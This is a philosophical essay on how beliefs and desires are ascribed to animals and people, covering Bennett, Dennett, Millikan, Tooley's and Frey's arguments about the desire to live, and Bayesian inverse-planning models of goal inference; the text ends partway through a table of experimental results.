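Commenters on the post disagreed about what fitness is. The author measures it by the number of copies of a gene, while one commenter insists that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite. If the environment can support only so many animals, A will spread through the whole species and B will disappear, even if A eventually drives the species to extinction. The commenter seems to be right about this. But a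 nobleman who wants a hundred great-grandchildren may not care what share of their generation they make up. If his neighbours' families grow faster than his, he could get what he wants while his genes become rarer.

### Why one act at a time explains nothing

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), describes the general difficulty as a triangle of belief, desire and behaviour. We can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we assume something about what it thinks, and vice versa. Fido's pawing, for example, fits both a desire for a bone and a desire for cool earth.

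Many pairs of belief and desire can explain any single act. If an animal climbs a tree, we could say that it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, that it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible, or that it wanted a mate and thought one was waiting. We could then invent a new pair for everything else it does in its life. Bennett calls this procedure worthless because it is too easy. We have no reason to choose one pair over another, and our explanations predict nothing, because the pair we choose for today's climb has no connection with the pair we choose for tomorrow's.

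Someone could use the same procedure to defend the claim that everybody wants fitness. If a man has a vasectomy, we can say that he wanted more descendants and thought the operation would make him more fertile. If that seems too implausible, we can say he thought that two well-educated children would give him more grandchildren than five neglected ones. We can always find some belief that makes an act serve fitness, so no counterexample can refute the claim.

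Bennett proposes two constraints on the beliefs and desires we ascribe to an animal. One ties beliefs to what reaches the animal's senses, so we shouldn't say that it thought there was a fire in the tree if it had seen no smoke and felt no heat. The other is an assumption that an animal's basic desires stay the same, change slowly or change for reasons we can observe. An animal that wanted food an hour ago may not want it now because it has just eaten, which we can see. Experimenters rely on the same idea when they let a rat fill up on pellets before a test. We have to work out beliefs and desires together, by looking for a theory of both that respects the constraints and fits the animal's behaviour over a long period.

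An animal might still have desires that change quickly without any outward sign. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, replies that nobody could predict or explain such an animal's behaviour, and that evolution has prevented such animals from existing.

These constraints let us test whether a desire for fitness explains the man's vasectomy. His doctor told him the operation would make him infertile, so he presumably believes it. The story about well-educated children is more plausible, but we can check whether he has ever thought about grandchildren, and whether evidence that larger families produce more grandchildren would change his mind. If it wouldn't, his supposed desire for fitness doesn't explain why he had the operation.

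### Bennett's rule

The constraints rule out wild explanations but don't settle how much thought to credit an animal with. Bennett's rule is that we should explain an animal's behaviour by a belief that P only if the concept of P unites the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs and nothing lower unites them.

He has no general definition of "higher" and "lower", but he describes three ways in which one explanation can be higher than another:

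- It mentions thoughts and the other doesn't. A lizard may shoot out its tongue because it wants a fly, or because a certain visual stimulus triggers the movement.
- It ascribes more complex thoughts. A dog may dig because it thinks there is a bone there, or because it thinks that it buried a bone there and that buried bones stay put.
- It ascribes thoughts that go beyond what the senses reveal. A monkey may call to send its companions up into the trees, or to make them believe that a leopard is close by.

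An example from Bennett's 1991 paper shows how the rule works:

1. An animal makes a particular cry whenever a black patch appears near the middle of a clear sky. It may think that it sees a predator and want to warn its group, but a simple reflex would explain the cry equally well.
2. An experimenter varies the circumstances and finds that the animal also makes the cry in response to dozens of other sights, sounds and smells. Each of these now needs a reflex of its own.
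3. She looks for one stimulus that was present every time, such as a faint smell. If she finds one, a single reflex explains all the cries after all.
4. If she finds none, and the occasions have nothing in common except that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, she may say that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby.

The cry can be the same every time, as long as the circumstances vary in the right way. Bennett adds that the belief about the predator explains the cry only together with a desire. The animal wants its companions to be safe and thinks crying out will make them safe.

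It is much harder to show that the animal wants its companions to *believe* something. If they always climb trees when they hear the cry, it may just want them up in the trees. If some run, some freeze and some dig, depending on where they are, it may want them to learn about the predator and act accordingly. It may also want only that nobody gets eaten, since all these responses have that result, and it could want this without any thought about what the others believe. Bennett concludes that the information would need several unrelated uses, as it might if the call announced an object that the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. He suspects that no nonhuman animal meets this standard.

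We can adapt the rule to desire. We should say that an animal wants G only if the occasions on which it acts have in common that it has evidence it can get G, and no simpler feature unites them. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical doesn't meet this condition, even if the waving usually brings it food, because the chemical is common to all those occasions. An animal meets it if it runs, climbs or digs in response to many different clues that food is available.

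The rule has to allow for mistakes, since an animal that wants flies may snap at a piece of bark. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we shouldn't say instead that the animal wants anything small and dark. He answers by looking at what else it does. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores bark the rest of the time, it probably wants flies and mistook the bark for a fly.

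This rule seems to favour the view that animals want fitness. A fox hunts mice, hides from dogs, courts vixens and feeds its cubs. Food, sex and safety are each at stake on only some of these occasions, but on nearly all of them the fox can increase its fitness. One could object that the fox has evidence only of mice and vixens, but the smell of a vixen is evidence of a chance to reproduce, much as the smell of a mouse is evidence of food.

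A better objection is that fitness no longer unites the occasions once a creature can learn that an act has stopped producing offspring. An animal that wants food and can learn will eventually give up a method of hunting that never works. People know that sex with reliable contraception won't give them children, but they still have it. So a desire for sex, rather than a desire for fitness, unites the occasions on which they seek it. The fox is a less clear case because it has presumably never connected mating with cubs. But that also means it doesn't treat a vixen as a means to having cubs, so we have no reason to ascribe more than a desire to mate.

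A nobleman arranges marriages, fights over inheritances and worries about heirs. A concern for descendants might explain all of this, but so might a concern for his family's name. If he has no legitimate son and adopts a stranger's child to carry on the name, while ignoring his own children by a servant, he wants the name to survive. If he seeks those children out and helps them to start families, he does seem to want descendants.

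### Morgan's canon

Psychologists have long followed a similar rule, known as Morgan's canon after the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, quotes Daniel Dennett's version: if two hypotheses fit an animal's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one that credits it with lower capacities. The canon only tells a researcher how to choose between hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, so a colleague may later propose a lower one that she missed. Bennett's own rule helps her search for lower hypotheses, because any such hypothesis has to describe what the occasions of the behaviour have in common.

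In 1990 Bennett thought the study of animal minds would not be worth doing without the canon, but a year later he wrote in *How to read minds in behavior* that "no deep truth underlies it". If two hypotheses predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is correct. Until then, the canon is only advice to expect the lower hypothesis to be correct. That is sensible on a planet where most minds are fairly simple, but it would be bad advice on a planet full of sophisticated ones, and it may be bad advice about human infants and chimpanzees. The canon doesn't help us choose when neither hypothesis is higher than the other.

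Sometimes two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, an animal might have the concepts of one, two and three but not four. Or it might also have the concept of four, but some obstacle prevents it from using that concept for anything except comparing groups of four with other groups. We should normally prefer the first hypothesis, but only because we ordinarily prefer simpler theories, and the second adds a concept and an obstacle without evidence for either.

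This seems right, and it means that the lower hypothesis isn't always the simpler one. A desire for fitness is arguably high but simple, whereas the alternative is a long list of separate desires for sex, children, status, sweet food and so on. Bennett prefers one unifying thought to a very long list when he discusses the monkey's call. In people, however, the list makes better predictions than the desire for fitness, because it predicts that people will want sex they know to be infertile and sweets they know to be bad for them.

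Wild animals seldom face choices that would show whether they want food for itself or only for the sake of fitness. But a fox that wanted food only for fitness would also need to believe that eating mice leads to more descendants. The hypothesis that it just wants mice ascribes fewer and less sophisticated mental states, so we have no reason to ascribe a desire for fitness unless the fox does something that only a concern for descendants could explain.

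### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

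Dennett holds that an agent has a belief or desire if it occurs in the "best (most predictive) interpretation" of the agent's behaviour. This is a form of interpretationism, although Dennett uses that word for a more relativistic view that he rejects. He thinks that anyone may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. In his example, Martians who knew enough physics might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't realize that he could have placed the same order with different movements.

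Almost anything can be interpreted as having beliefs and desires. For example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, since it never moves. Dennett answers that this gives us no predictions we didn't already have. He is more willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to thermostats. Bennett thinks Dennett should exclude them too, because a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. On Bennett's view, we should ascribe beliefs and desires only when doing so unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains.

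Dennett lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment among the most basic human desires. He says that citing any of these normally ends the question "Why?" If people wanted comfort and entertainment for the sake of procreation, procreation would be a further answer to that question. His list therefore fits the view that people want several things for their own sake, including children.

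Ascribing a desire for fitness also predicts men's behaviour badly. An observer who assumed that all men wanted fitness would expect them to pay to donate sperm, and would not expect condoms to be so widely sold. But if one man did spend his savings on donating as often as possible, and cared about little else, Dennett would have to say that he wanted something like fitness.

People's statements about their ambitions are less reliable than they look because, as Dennett points out, we often have to express a more specific desire than we have, like a diner who orders baked beans and then has to say how many. Once we have said it, we may come to want exactly that. A duke who swears that his line will last a thousand years may at first want only his sons to prosper, but after repeating the oath for a decade, he might want the thousand years as well.

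Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, and better than any others. He thinks there is then no fact about which one gives the agent's real desires, and Bennett agrees. Dennett expects such cases to matter little in practice when the agents are people. Methods that compute goals from behaviour face the same indeterminacy in mathematical form.

A mother who is devoted to her children, all of whom carry her genes, may want these particular children to flourish, or she may want whoever carries her genes to flourish. Everything she has done fits both desires. But if she would love a child just as much after learning that the hospital had sent her home with another family's baby ten years ago, then her desire was about the child all along. Dennett can accept this if the best interpretation covers what she would do as well as what she has done.

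### The realist's complaint

Realists about desire think that an agent's desires are facts about its inner states, and that observers can fail to discover these facts even in the best conditions. On the crudest version of this view, finding out what someone wants is like finding out whether she has a virus.

In *Interpretivism*, Byrne objects to the idea that an ideal interpreter could discover everything a person believes or wants. Suppose that on a walk you see a rabbit, think "a rabbit", show no sign of having noticed it and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit ahead, but someone who watched you the whole time wouldn't know. We could give the interpreter a list of everything you would have done in other circumstances, such as mentioning the rabbit to a hunter if you had met one. But no real observer has such a list, so an interpreter who had it would no longer be an idealized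 version of a real observer. The same problem arises for a brief wish that you never act on.

This is a good argument against defining desires in terms of an interpreter, but as Byrne emphasizes, it doesn't refute the view that desires depend on how a person is disposed to behave. The mother's reaction to the hospital's mistake is relevant whether or not anyone could predict it.

Another objection is that the right behaviour might have the wrong causes. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, which a computer on Mars controls using a huge list of what a typical person would do in every situation. He thought the body would have no beliefs or desires, but Byrne finds this debatable. Bennett is unsure about a similar case, in which an animal's brain contains thousands of separate mechanisms, one for each kind of situation, and nothing in it is responsible for the overall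 pattern of behaviour. He is sometimes strongly inclined to say the animal would have the belief anyway.

The fox is in much the same position with fitness. Hunger, fear and lust each drive different behaviour, and together they lead foxes to leave descendants. A realist will say that nothing inside the fox is about fitness. Someone who cares only about patterns of behaviour can't rule out fitness as the goal so easily, and has to rely on cases where the pattern breaks down. People break it when they use contraception, so for people the two views lead to the same answer.

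### Content from biological function

Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, thinks Dennett is wrong to treat the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, which he does even when interpreting the products of evolution. In her view, when we ascribe a belief or desire to an animal, we are guessing at the effects of a certain kind of natural design. What the state is about depends on what natural selection or learning shaped it to do.

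Millikan's central notion is proper function, which for an organ or instinct is roughly something its ancestors did that helped spread the genes responsible for it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by doing so. A natural extension is that a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about.

Millikan accepts some indeterminacy, but she thinks it doesn't spread from one belief or desire to all the others. A frog flicks its tongue at a small dark speck that crosses its field of vision. She denies that the frog's eye signals a dark speck, because catching specks never helped a frog to reproduce unless they were food. But the signal could mean a fly, nutrition for a frog, or certain protein molecules, and she sees no principled way to choose. Bennett would settle the matter by looking at the frog's other dealings with flies. Dennett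 also appeals to evolution, and Bennett objects that people ascribed desires to each other for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan could reply that people also talked about water for centuries before they knew what it was made of.

If we take a desire's content from its function, we may ascribe too much. Selection preserved sexual desire because sex led to offspring. If offspring are what sexual desire is for, a couple who use contraception fail to get what they want whenever they have sex, which is absurd. And since every inherited desire survived by helping genes to spread, all such desires may seem to be for spreading genes. DeLancey, in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, raises a similar worry about memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. If a meme can have a purpose, it is hard to see what purpose it could have except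 to get copied.

The definition of a proper function rules out the more extreme conclusion. A function must help to explain why genes spread, and the spread of genes can't explain itself. But sex, conception, birth and the survival of children all help to explain it, so the definition doesn't tell us which of them sexual desire is for. This vagueness matters little in the frog's case, but whether the couple's desire is satisfied depends on which of these it is for.

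One solution is to choose the effect that distinguishes a desire from other desires. Hunger and lust both eventually lead to descendants, but hunger does so through food and lust through sex. This gives the sensible answer that hungry people want food and lustful people want sex. But the history of selection doesn't favour that effect over a later one, and we choose it partly because it fits how people behave.

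Millikan warns that an effect can be regular and predictable without being a goal. For example, James wins people over by admiring their children and pets, but he does it because he adores all children and animals, not because he wants to be liked. The example helps only a little in deciding whether fitness is a goal, since sexual desire exists today partly because it led to offspring, while popularity need not be part of why James's affection exists.

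On Millikan's account, learning as well as selection can give a state its content, so an individual can have a desire that evolution never gave the species. A duchess who learns how families rise and fall, and organizes her life around having as many descendants as possible, could want just that. Millikan's defenders could call this, roughly described, a desire for fitness. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) argues that reports of belief describe what someone believes but never specify its exact content. The same may be true of reports of desire.

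But even a rough description of what she wants should predict her choices. Her great-grandchild and her sister's grandchild each carry, on average, an eighth of her genes. If she would gladly ruin her sister's family to gain one more great-grandchild, she wants descendants and doesn't care about spreading her genes through other relatives. If she would be equally pleased by either birth, and would give up her plans for any great-grandchild who turned out to be unrelated to her, we could reasonably say she wants her genes to spread, even if she talks only about blood.

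## Can a being without a concept of itself want to go on living?

Survival is a more familiar goal than reproductive fitness, but it is also hard to ascribe. A fleeing gazelle may want to stay alive or only to escape. The difference matters a great deal to philosophers who write about abortion, infanticide and the killing of animals. Some of them argue that killing a creature painlessly wrongs it only if it can want to go on living, and that it can want this only if it has a concept of itself.

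### Tooley's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*. It runs roughly like this:

1. An individual has a right to something only if it is capable of desiring that thing.
2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. To desire something is to desire that a proposition be true, and nobody can do this without having the concepts in the proposition.
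4. So a creature can desire to continue to exist as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of such a subject and believes that it is one.
5. So only a creature that meets these conditions has a right to life.

Tooley bases the link between rights and desires on cases of consent. If a man asks you to destroy his car, you don't violate his right to it by doing so. But a man still has a right to life while he is asleep, or while a passing depression makes him wish he were dead. Tooley therefore adds that we can violate someone's right to a thing if he would want it were he not unconscious, emotionally disturbed or conditioned to reject it. All these people, however, have the concepts needed for the desire they lack.

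To explain what a right to life protects, Tooley imagines a future technology that replaces all of a man's memories, beliefs and personality traits. The man's body survives, but Tooley thinks the procedure destroys him and violates his right to life.

Tooley's claim that desires require concepts is stronger than the conceptual constraint, because it limits which desires a creature can have and not just which words an observer may use to state them. Anyone who accepts nonconceptual desires will reject his claim as a general rule. If Peacocke is right about perception, an animal could want to be at the lake without having a concept of itself, and it would have to be alive to get there. But Peacocke also thought that such an animal could not represent truths about itself that it has no way of perceiving. That it is a "continuing subject of experiences", in Tooley's phrase, seems to be such a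 truth, so Tooley may be right about the desire to go on living even if he is wrong about desires in general.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Self-consciousness and moral status* (2015) disputes the link between rights and desires instead. A four-year-old has a right to an education she doesn't want, and being able to want a weekend in Oslo doesn't oblige anyone to let you have one. Neither example refutes Tooley's considered view, which requires only that the capacity for a desire be necessary for the corresponding right. The Oslo example shows that the capacity isn't sufficient, and the four-year-old is presumably capable of wanting to go to school.

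Babies are a harder case for Tooley. Suppose a nurse gives a newborn a drug that painlessly destroys its hearing. The baby has no concept of hearing, but the nurse seems to have violated one of its rights. Tooley could say that she has wronged the person the baby will become. If she killed the baby, there would be no such person, so on his view killing it could be less wrong than deafening it. Many people would rather give up the link between rights and desires than accept that.

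### Kittens, babies and adult animals

Tooley thinks his account explains a common attitude to kittens. Most people would rather be tortured for an hour than killed, yet they think it much worse to torture a newborn kitten for an hour than to kill it. According to Tooley, a kitten without a concept of self can't want that it not suffer, but it can want a certain sensation to stop, so it can have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life.

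However, if the kitten wants only for the sensation to stop, killing the kitten would give it what it wants. Its desire might exclude some ways of ending the pain, just as Millie wanted milk but not spoiled milk. We can tell that Millie doesn't want the spoiled milk because she knows about it and leaves it alone. We can't test the kitten this way, because we can't offer it death in a form that it would understand and could refuse.

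Tooley concludes that newborn babies have no right to life either, because they, like newborn kittens, lack the concept of a continuing self. Until psychologists discover when children acquire this concept, he suggests permitting infanticide for a fixed period after birth, such as a week. He calls it "virtually certain" that babies lack the concept at that age, though the abstract of *Abortion and infanticide* describes his conclusion about infants as tentative.

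Critics have mostly attacked Tooley's ethics. *Beyond infanticide* argues that accounts that permit infanticide also fail to prohibit considerably worse things. Grisez, in *When Do People Begin?*, objects that Tooley assumes without argument that the morality of what we do to others depends on how it affects whether they get what they want. Both objections could succeed even if Tooley is right that babies can't want to go on living.

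Tooley did not think a creature needs language to have concepts, so it may take subtle experiments to find out which animals think of themselves as continuing subjects. If adult cats, dogs or polar bears do, he says, we may be "murdering innocent persons".

He later revised the requirement. In his 1983 book, which Grisez quotes, he bases the right to life on being "an enduring subject of non-momentary interests". Such a subject must have a sense of time, the concept of a continuing subject of mental states and a capacity for episodes of thought, or have had them at some time in the past. Sleeping people therefore no longer need an exception.

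In his 2012 chapter *Are Nonhuman Animals Persons?*, Tooley emphasizes being a continuing subject whose mental states are psychologically connected over time. Memories and intentions connect a creature's mental states whether or not it has a concept of that connection. So animals that the 1972 argument would exclude could meet a requirement of this kind.

### Frey's argument from language

Tooley's kitten at least wants its pain to stop. The philosopher R. G. Frey argued in his 1980 book *Interests and Rights* that animals have no desires at all. His main example is a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible. The collector wants one because he believes that his collection lacks one, and Frey held that what he believes is that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. The argument is:

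1. Only creatures with desires have interests of the kind that matter morally.
2. A creature can desire something only if it has a suitable belief, such as the belief that it lacks the thing.
3. To believe something is to believe that a sentence is true.
4. Creatures without language cannot believe that a sentence is true.
5. So creatures without language have no beliefs, no desires and no interests of this kind.

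Davidson had argued that believers need the concept of belief. Frey reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps by treating sentences as the objects of belief, but that assumption is the weakest part of his argument. A Finn and a Korean who share no language can both believe that it is raining. Frey could say that their sentences mean the same, but then they would share a meaning rather than a sentence.

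Tom Regan, the American philosopher who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), replied that Frey's view would make it impossible to learn a first language. A child who hears her father say "ball" must already have some belief about which thing he is showing her. If children have beliefs before they have sentences, animals could have them too. Regan thought many mammals have beliefs and desires.

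Others have questioned whether every desire needs a belief, since a dog might simply want a bone without believing that it lacks one. Frey replied that if the dog is unaware of this simple desire, we have no good reason to call it a desire, and that if the dog is aware of it, the dog must be self-conscious, which he thought was impossible without language.

Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. The envious woman seemed to want her colleague to fail without being aware of wanting it, and her behaviour gave us reason to say so. A dog can also be aware of the bone, and that it is out of reach, without being aware of its own desire. In *Taking Animals Seriously* (1996), David DeGrazia accordingly ascribes desires to animals based on what they are disposed to do and feel.

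Frey accepted that animals suffer. In a passage reproduced in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), he says they are conscious but lack the "reflective awareness" that lets us see our experiences and acts as our own. Accepting that they suffer causes him trouble, since it is hard to see how a dog could suffer from a thorn in its paw without wanting the pain to stop.

Rowlands (2016), in *Are Animals Persons*, argues that many animals can have a kind of self-awareness that doesn't require reflection, and that it gives a mental life enough unity to make some of them persons. A dog with a thorn in its paw licks that paw without having to work out whose pain it is. That may be all the self-awareness it needs to want relief, but thinking of itself as something that could still exist next year would take much more.

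### Caring about a whole life

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, allows that cows care about things but denies that they can care about their lives. His argument is:

1. A cow cannot conceive of itself as persisting through time.
2. So it cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments it has.
3. Nothing can be good or bad in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it.
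4. So individual moments can be good or bad for a cow, but its life as a whole has no value for it.
5. Death doesn't make any moment bad for the cow, because once it is dead it no longer exists.
6. So death cannot harm a cow.

Velleman holds that a cow's good moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". Humans are different because they can care how their life stories go, and an early death can spoil the story.

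Velleman assumes the first step without arguing for it, and the conclusion is doubtful even if he is right about cows. Suppose a vet can choose between a treatment that leaves a cow in pain for a day and one that leaves her in pain for a month. The shorter treatment seems better for the cow. Velleman can explain this by saying that the longer one contains more moments that are bad for her, each at its own time. But then killing a healthy cow prevents many moments that would each have been good for her. Velleman would reply that the dead cow isn't there to miss them. By the same reasoning, putting down a cow in incurable agony does her no good, which few vets would accept.

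Some evidence suggests that animals care about more than the present moment. *Summary*, an online digest of a paper by Heather Browning and Walter Veit, mentions research in which animals appear frustrated when the quality of their lives drops. In a standard experiment, rats used to a strong sugar solution drink less of a weak one than rats that have never had anything better. So a rat's past affects how it reacts to what it has now. To show that it also cares about the order of events, we would need to find that it chooses an improving sequence over a declining one before either begins.

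The philosopher Ruth Cigman had reached a similar conclusion in 1981, in *Death, Misfortune, and Species Inequality*. She used Bernard Williams's notion of a categorical desire, one that gives someone a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a novel. The desire for dinner is normally not categorical, because we want dinner only on the assumption that we will be alive to need it. Cigman held that death is a misfortune only for creatures that can have categorical desires. She thought such desires require an understanding of distant possibilities, of death, and of life as something of value. She granted that animals cling to life when they are in danger, but she distinguished clinging to life blindly from valuing it.

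Cigman seems to confuse two desires. A novelist can be determined to finish her book without ever thinking about death or the value of life. Her desire gives her a reason to stay alive because she has to be alive to write. The concepts Cigman lists are needed for a different desire, to live for the sake of living, which even people may not often have.

### Desires that death would frustrate

If a categorical desire doesn't have to be about life, some animals might have one. Peter Singer argues that beings that can't see themselves as having a future have no preferences about their own future existence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre replies that an interest in the future doesn't have to be an interest in oneself. A man may care whether a certain child succeeds, and a salmon has an interest in getting all the way up the stream. Death would stop the salmon from getting there, whether or not it has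 a concept of itself.

The salmon may not want anything, since its swimming could be as automatic as a plover's display. A dog trying to get back to her puppies is a better example. If she tries the door, then tries the window, then digs under the fence, we have good reason to think she wants to reach them. She won't reach them if she dies on the way.

A defender of Cigman could answer that all animal desires are conditional, like the desire for dinner. If Fido wants his dinner only on condition that he is still hungry this evening, then killing him at noon cancels the desire rather than frustrating it, just as Derek's loss of interest in swimming was supposed to cancel his. But this is less plausible for the dog with puppies. Animals sometimes risk their lives to defend their young, which suggests that their desire for the young to be safe doesn't depend on the parents being there to enjoy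 it. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the animals understood the risk.

Animals also sometimes prepare for needs they don't yet have. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues reported an experiment with eight western scrub-jays, birds that store food. Each bird alternated between waking up in a room where it always got breakfast and one where it never did. After three mornings in each, the birds unexpectedly got a bowl of pine nuts in the evening, along with places to hide them in both rooms. They hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

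The jays might just have associated that room with hunger. In a further experiment, they always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. They tended to store in each room the food they didn't get there, which an association with hunger doesn't explain. But a simple tendency to hide food where they hadn't found that food before might explain it.

If the jays were planning, they wanted something for the next day, and a jay that died overnight would not get it. But the experiment doesn't require a jay to think about whether it will be alive in the morning. It could want nuts in that room at breakfast time without thinking about its own survival, much as Nora can want milk in the fridge without thinking about hers.

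Gary Varner distinguishes animals that live entirely in the present from "near-persons", which have a strong sense of themselves in the past and future but no sense of their lives as a story. Comstock adds an intermediate category, "far-persons", which can travel mentally through time, but not very far. DeGrazia similarly suggests that an animal carrying out an intention seems to need some awareness of itself as lasting long enough to finish. One could object that it only needs to keep track of the task. But if DeGrazia and Comstock are right, wanting to go on living comes in degrees, and an animal could want to be alive this evening even though it couldn't want to live another ten years.

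### Interests that need no desire

Regan distinguished what an individual takes an interest in from what is in its interest. An antibiotic is in the interest of a dog with an infected tooth, even if the dog spits it out. Regan held that an early death harms an animal because it removes every further chance of satisfaction, even if the animal has no idea what death is. DeGrazia likewise explains the harm of death by the opportunities it takes away. Faria argues that if death is bad at all, then on certain assumptions it is bad for animals too.

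Frey objected that if whatever is good for a thing counts as an interest, then tractors have interests, because oil is good for them. Regan's supporters can reply by restricting the relevant interests to creatures that can feel, since nothing that happens to a tractor is pleasant or unpleasant for it.

In Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, Belshaw accepts that pain is always bad for animals but denies that a sudden and painless death is. His critic Petrică Nițoaia thinks such a death is bad for animals even if they have no express desire to live. If Nițoaia and Regan are right, the ethics of killing animals depends much less on what animals want than Tooley supposed. But we can't infer that a cow wants to live from the fact that living is good for her, any more than we can infer that the dog wants the antibiotic.

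### What flight from a lion shows

Singer says that the struggles of a fish on a hook show only a preference for something painful or frightening to stop. The gazelle's flight might not show even a desire, because it could come from some other state that has the function of keeping gazelles alive.

We can test whether a gazelle wants to escape by changing what it knows. If it grazes calmly near a lion after learning that the lion is behind a strong fence, the sight of a lion doesn't automatically make it run. If it also runs, hides or wades into a river depending on which will work, it probably wants to get away. Its fear may still have the function of keeping it alive without being a desire to stay alive, just as sexual desire may have the function of producing offspring without being a desire for them.

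It is much harder to show that the gazelle wants to survive. It avoids lions and cliffs and looks for grass and water, but fear, hunger and thirst explain this behaviour, and the animal can feel these without any idea of death. Bennett's rule may seem to favour a desire to live, because survival is at stake each time, but the two explanations make different predictions only when something threatens the gazelle's life without frightening it, hurting it or leaving it in need.

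Imagine a sweet plant that kills painlessly a day after an animal eats it. An animal that has watched several companions eat the plant and die now refuses it. Perhaps the bodies frightened it and it connects the plant with them. To rule this out, an experimenter could use another plant that only puts animals into a long, deep sleep. If the animal goes back to that plant once its companions wake up, but never touches the deadly one, it is responding to the difference between sleep and death. If it also gave up food it likes for a bitter leaf it had seen keep others alive, and acted similarly when facing quite different dangers, a desire to stay alive would best explain its behavior.

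Making an animal choose between survival and something else it wants would be cruel, and failing to choose survival would prove little about whether it wants to live. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a limited time each day in which they could press one lever for food and another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some of the rats chose the stimulation even though they were starving. They may have had no desire to live, or they may not have known that they would die without the food. They may also have been unable to resist the stimulation, like people who want to live but can't give up a drug that is killing them.

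How animals treat their dead is even weaker evidence. Ants carry away dead nestmates because of a smell. Some chimpanzee behavior is harder to explain so simply. In 2010, James Anderson and colleagues described the death of an elderly female in a Scottish safari park. The other chimpanzees groomed her shortly before she died, then seemed to check her for signs of life, and her daughter stayed near the body through the night. The same year, Dora Biro and colleagues reported that two mothers at Bossou, in Guinea, had carried their dead infants for 19 and 68 days.

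The mothers may not have understood that their infants were dead, or they may have understood and been unwilling to part with them, as people sometimes are. Even a chimpanzee who knows that her infant will never move again might not realize that she could die too. She would have to realize this to want to prevent her own death, but not to want to be with her other offspring tomorrow.

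## Computing goals from behaviour

When we say that a gazelle runs because it wants to escape, we assume that gazelles tend to do what will get them what they want. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this assumption into formulas that predict how an agent with a given goal would act. They then invert these formulas to infer an agent's goal from its actions.

### Bayes' rule for goals

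The calculation needs a list of goals the agent might have and an estimate of how plausible each one was beforehand. It also needs a rule for how likely an agent with each goal is to take each action. Bayes' rule combines these:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The probability that an agent has a goal, given what it did, is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would have done it, multiplied by the probability of the goal before anyone saw the agent act.

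A common rule assumes that an agent chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is how well the option serves the goal and β is how reliably the agent picks what it wants. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the best option.

Suppose Fido picks a bone (A) over a ball (B) three times. Let u be 1 for the thing he wants and 0 for the other, and let β be 2.

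- If he wants the bone, his chance of picking it each time is e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.
- If he wants the ball, his chance of picking the bone is 1 / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.12.
- Each choice of the bone therefore multiplies the odds that he wants it by e² ≈ 7.4, and three choices multiply them by e⁶ ≈ 403.

If the two goals were equally plausible at the start, the odds are about 403 to 1 that Fido wants the bone. With β = 0.5, the same three choices would give odds of only about 4.5 to 1, so the result depends heavily on how reliable we take Fido to be. The formula also compares only the goals on the list. If Fido really wants whatever smells of meat and that goal isn't listed, we will still be almost certain that he wants the bone.

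### How people judge where a figure is heading

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people ascribe goals in roughly this way. The researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and said the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

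In some mazes, a wall with a gap in it stood between the alien and the goals. If the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated goal A, in the upper corner, nearly twice as likely as goal B, in the lower corner. An alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. When the wall had no gap, participants who saw the same path were undecided between A and B.

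In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel to its goal and then judged which route it would take from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with the predictions of four models. All of them assumed that aliens usually take short routes, but they differed in what they assumed about goals. The correlations were as follows, where 1 would be a perfect match:

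| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It sometimes changes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

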